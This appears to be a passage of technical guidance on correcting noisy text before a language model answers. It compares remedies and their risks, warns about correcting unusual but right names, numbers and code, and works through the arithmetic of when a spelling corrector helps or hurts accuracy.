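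### Choosing a remedy and avoiding false corrections

| Noise | First remedy to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless symbols | delete them with a program | the symbol may matter elsewhere, like `*` in code |
| Lightly scrambled words | ask for a clean copy before the answer | the model may rely on a wrong guess |
| A misspelt fixed instruction | correct it once and have a person check it | replaced words may go unnoticed |
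| Typos in search queries | correct the spelling before the search | a rare name may become a common word |
| Heavy noise from a known source | train on errors from that source | lower accuracy on clean text |
| Spacing that spoils the answer format | restrict the answers | a valid answer may hide a misunderstanding |
| Irrelevant passages | select the relevant ones first | the selection may omit the evidence |
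| Lost digits or names | find the original or ask the user | delay |

Correction is most dangerous when unusual text is right. Changing "Jon Smyth" to "John Smith" may bring up another customer's account. A notice period of 45 days may become the more common 30. If a programmer asks why a program won't start, changing `retrun` to `return` removes the error they are asking about, and the model may reply that the code is fine.

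One safeguard is to replace names, numbers and code with labels such as NUM1 before correcting the text and put the originals back afterwards. A program can check that every label still appears exactly once. Using labels prevents new errors in the protected parts but leaves existing ones, so a digit that a scanner misread will still be wrong.

A tester should also run the corrector on clean text, because it can spoil answers that would have been right. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 messages contain typos, and that correcting them turns 8 wrong answers into right ones. If the corrector also spoils 1% of the answers to the 900 clean messages, it causes 9 new errors, one more than it fixes. If 200 messages contained typos, it would fix 16 answers and spoil 8. Whether a corrector helps a service can therefore depend on how much of the text is damaged.
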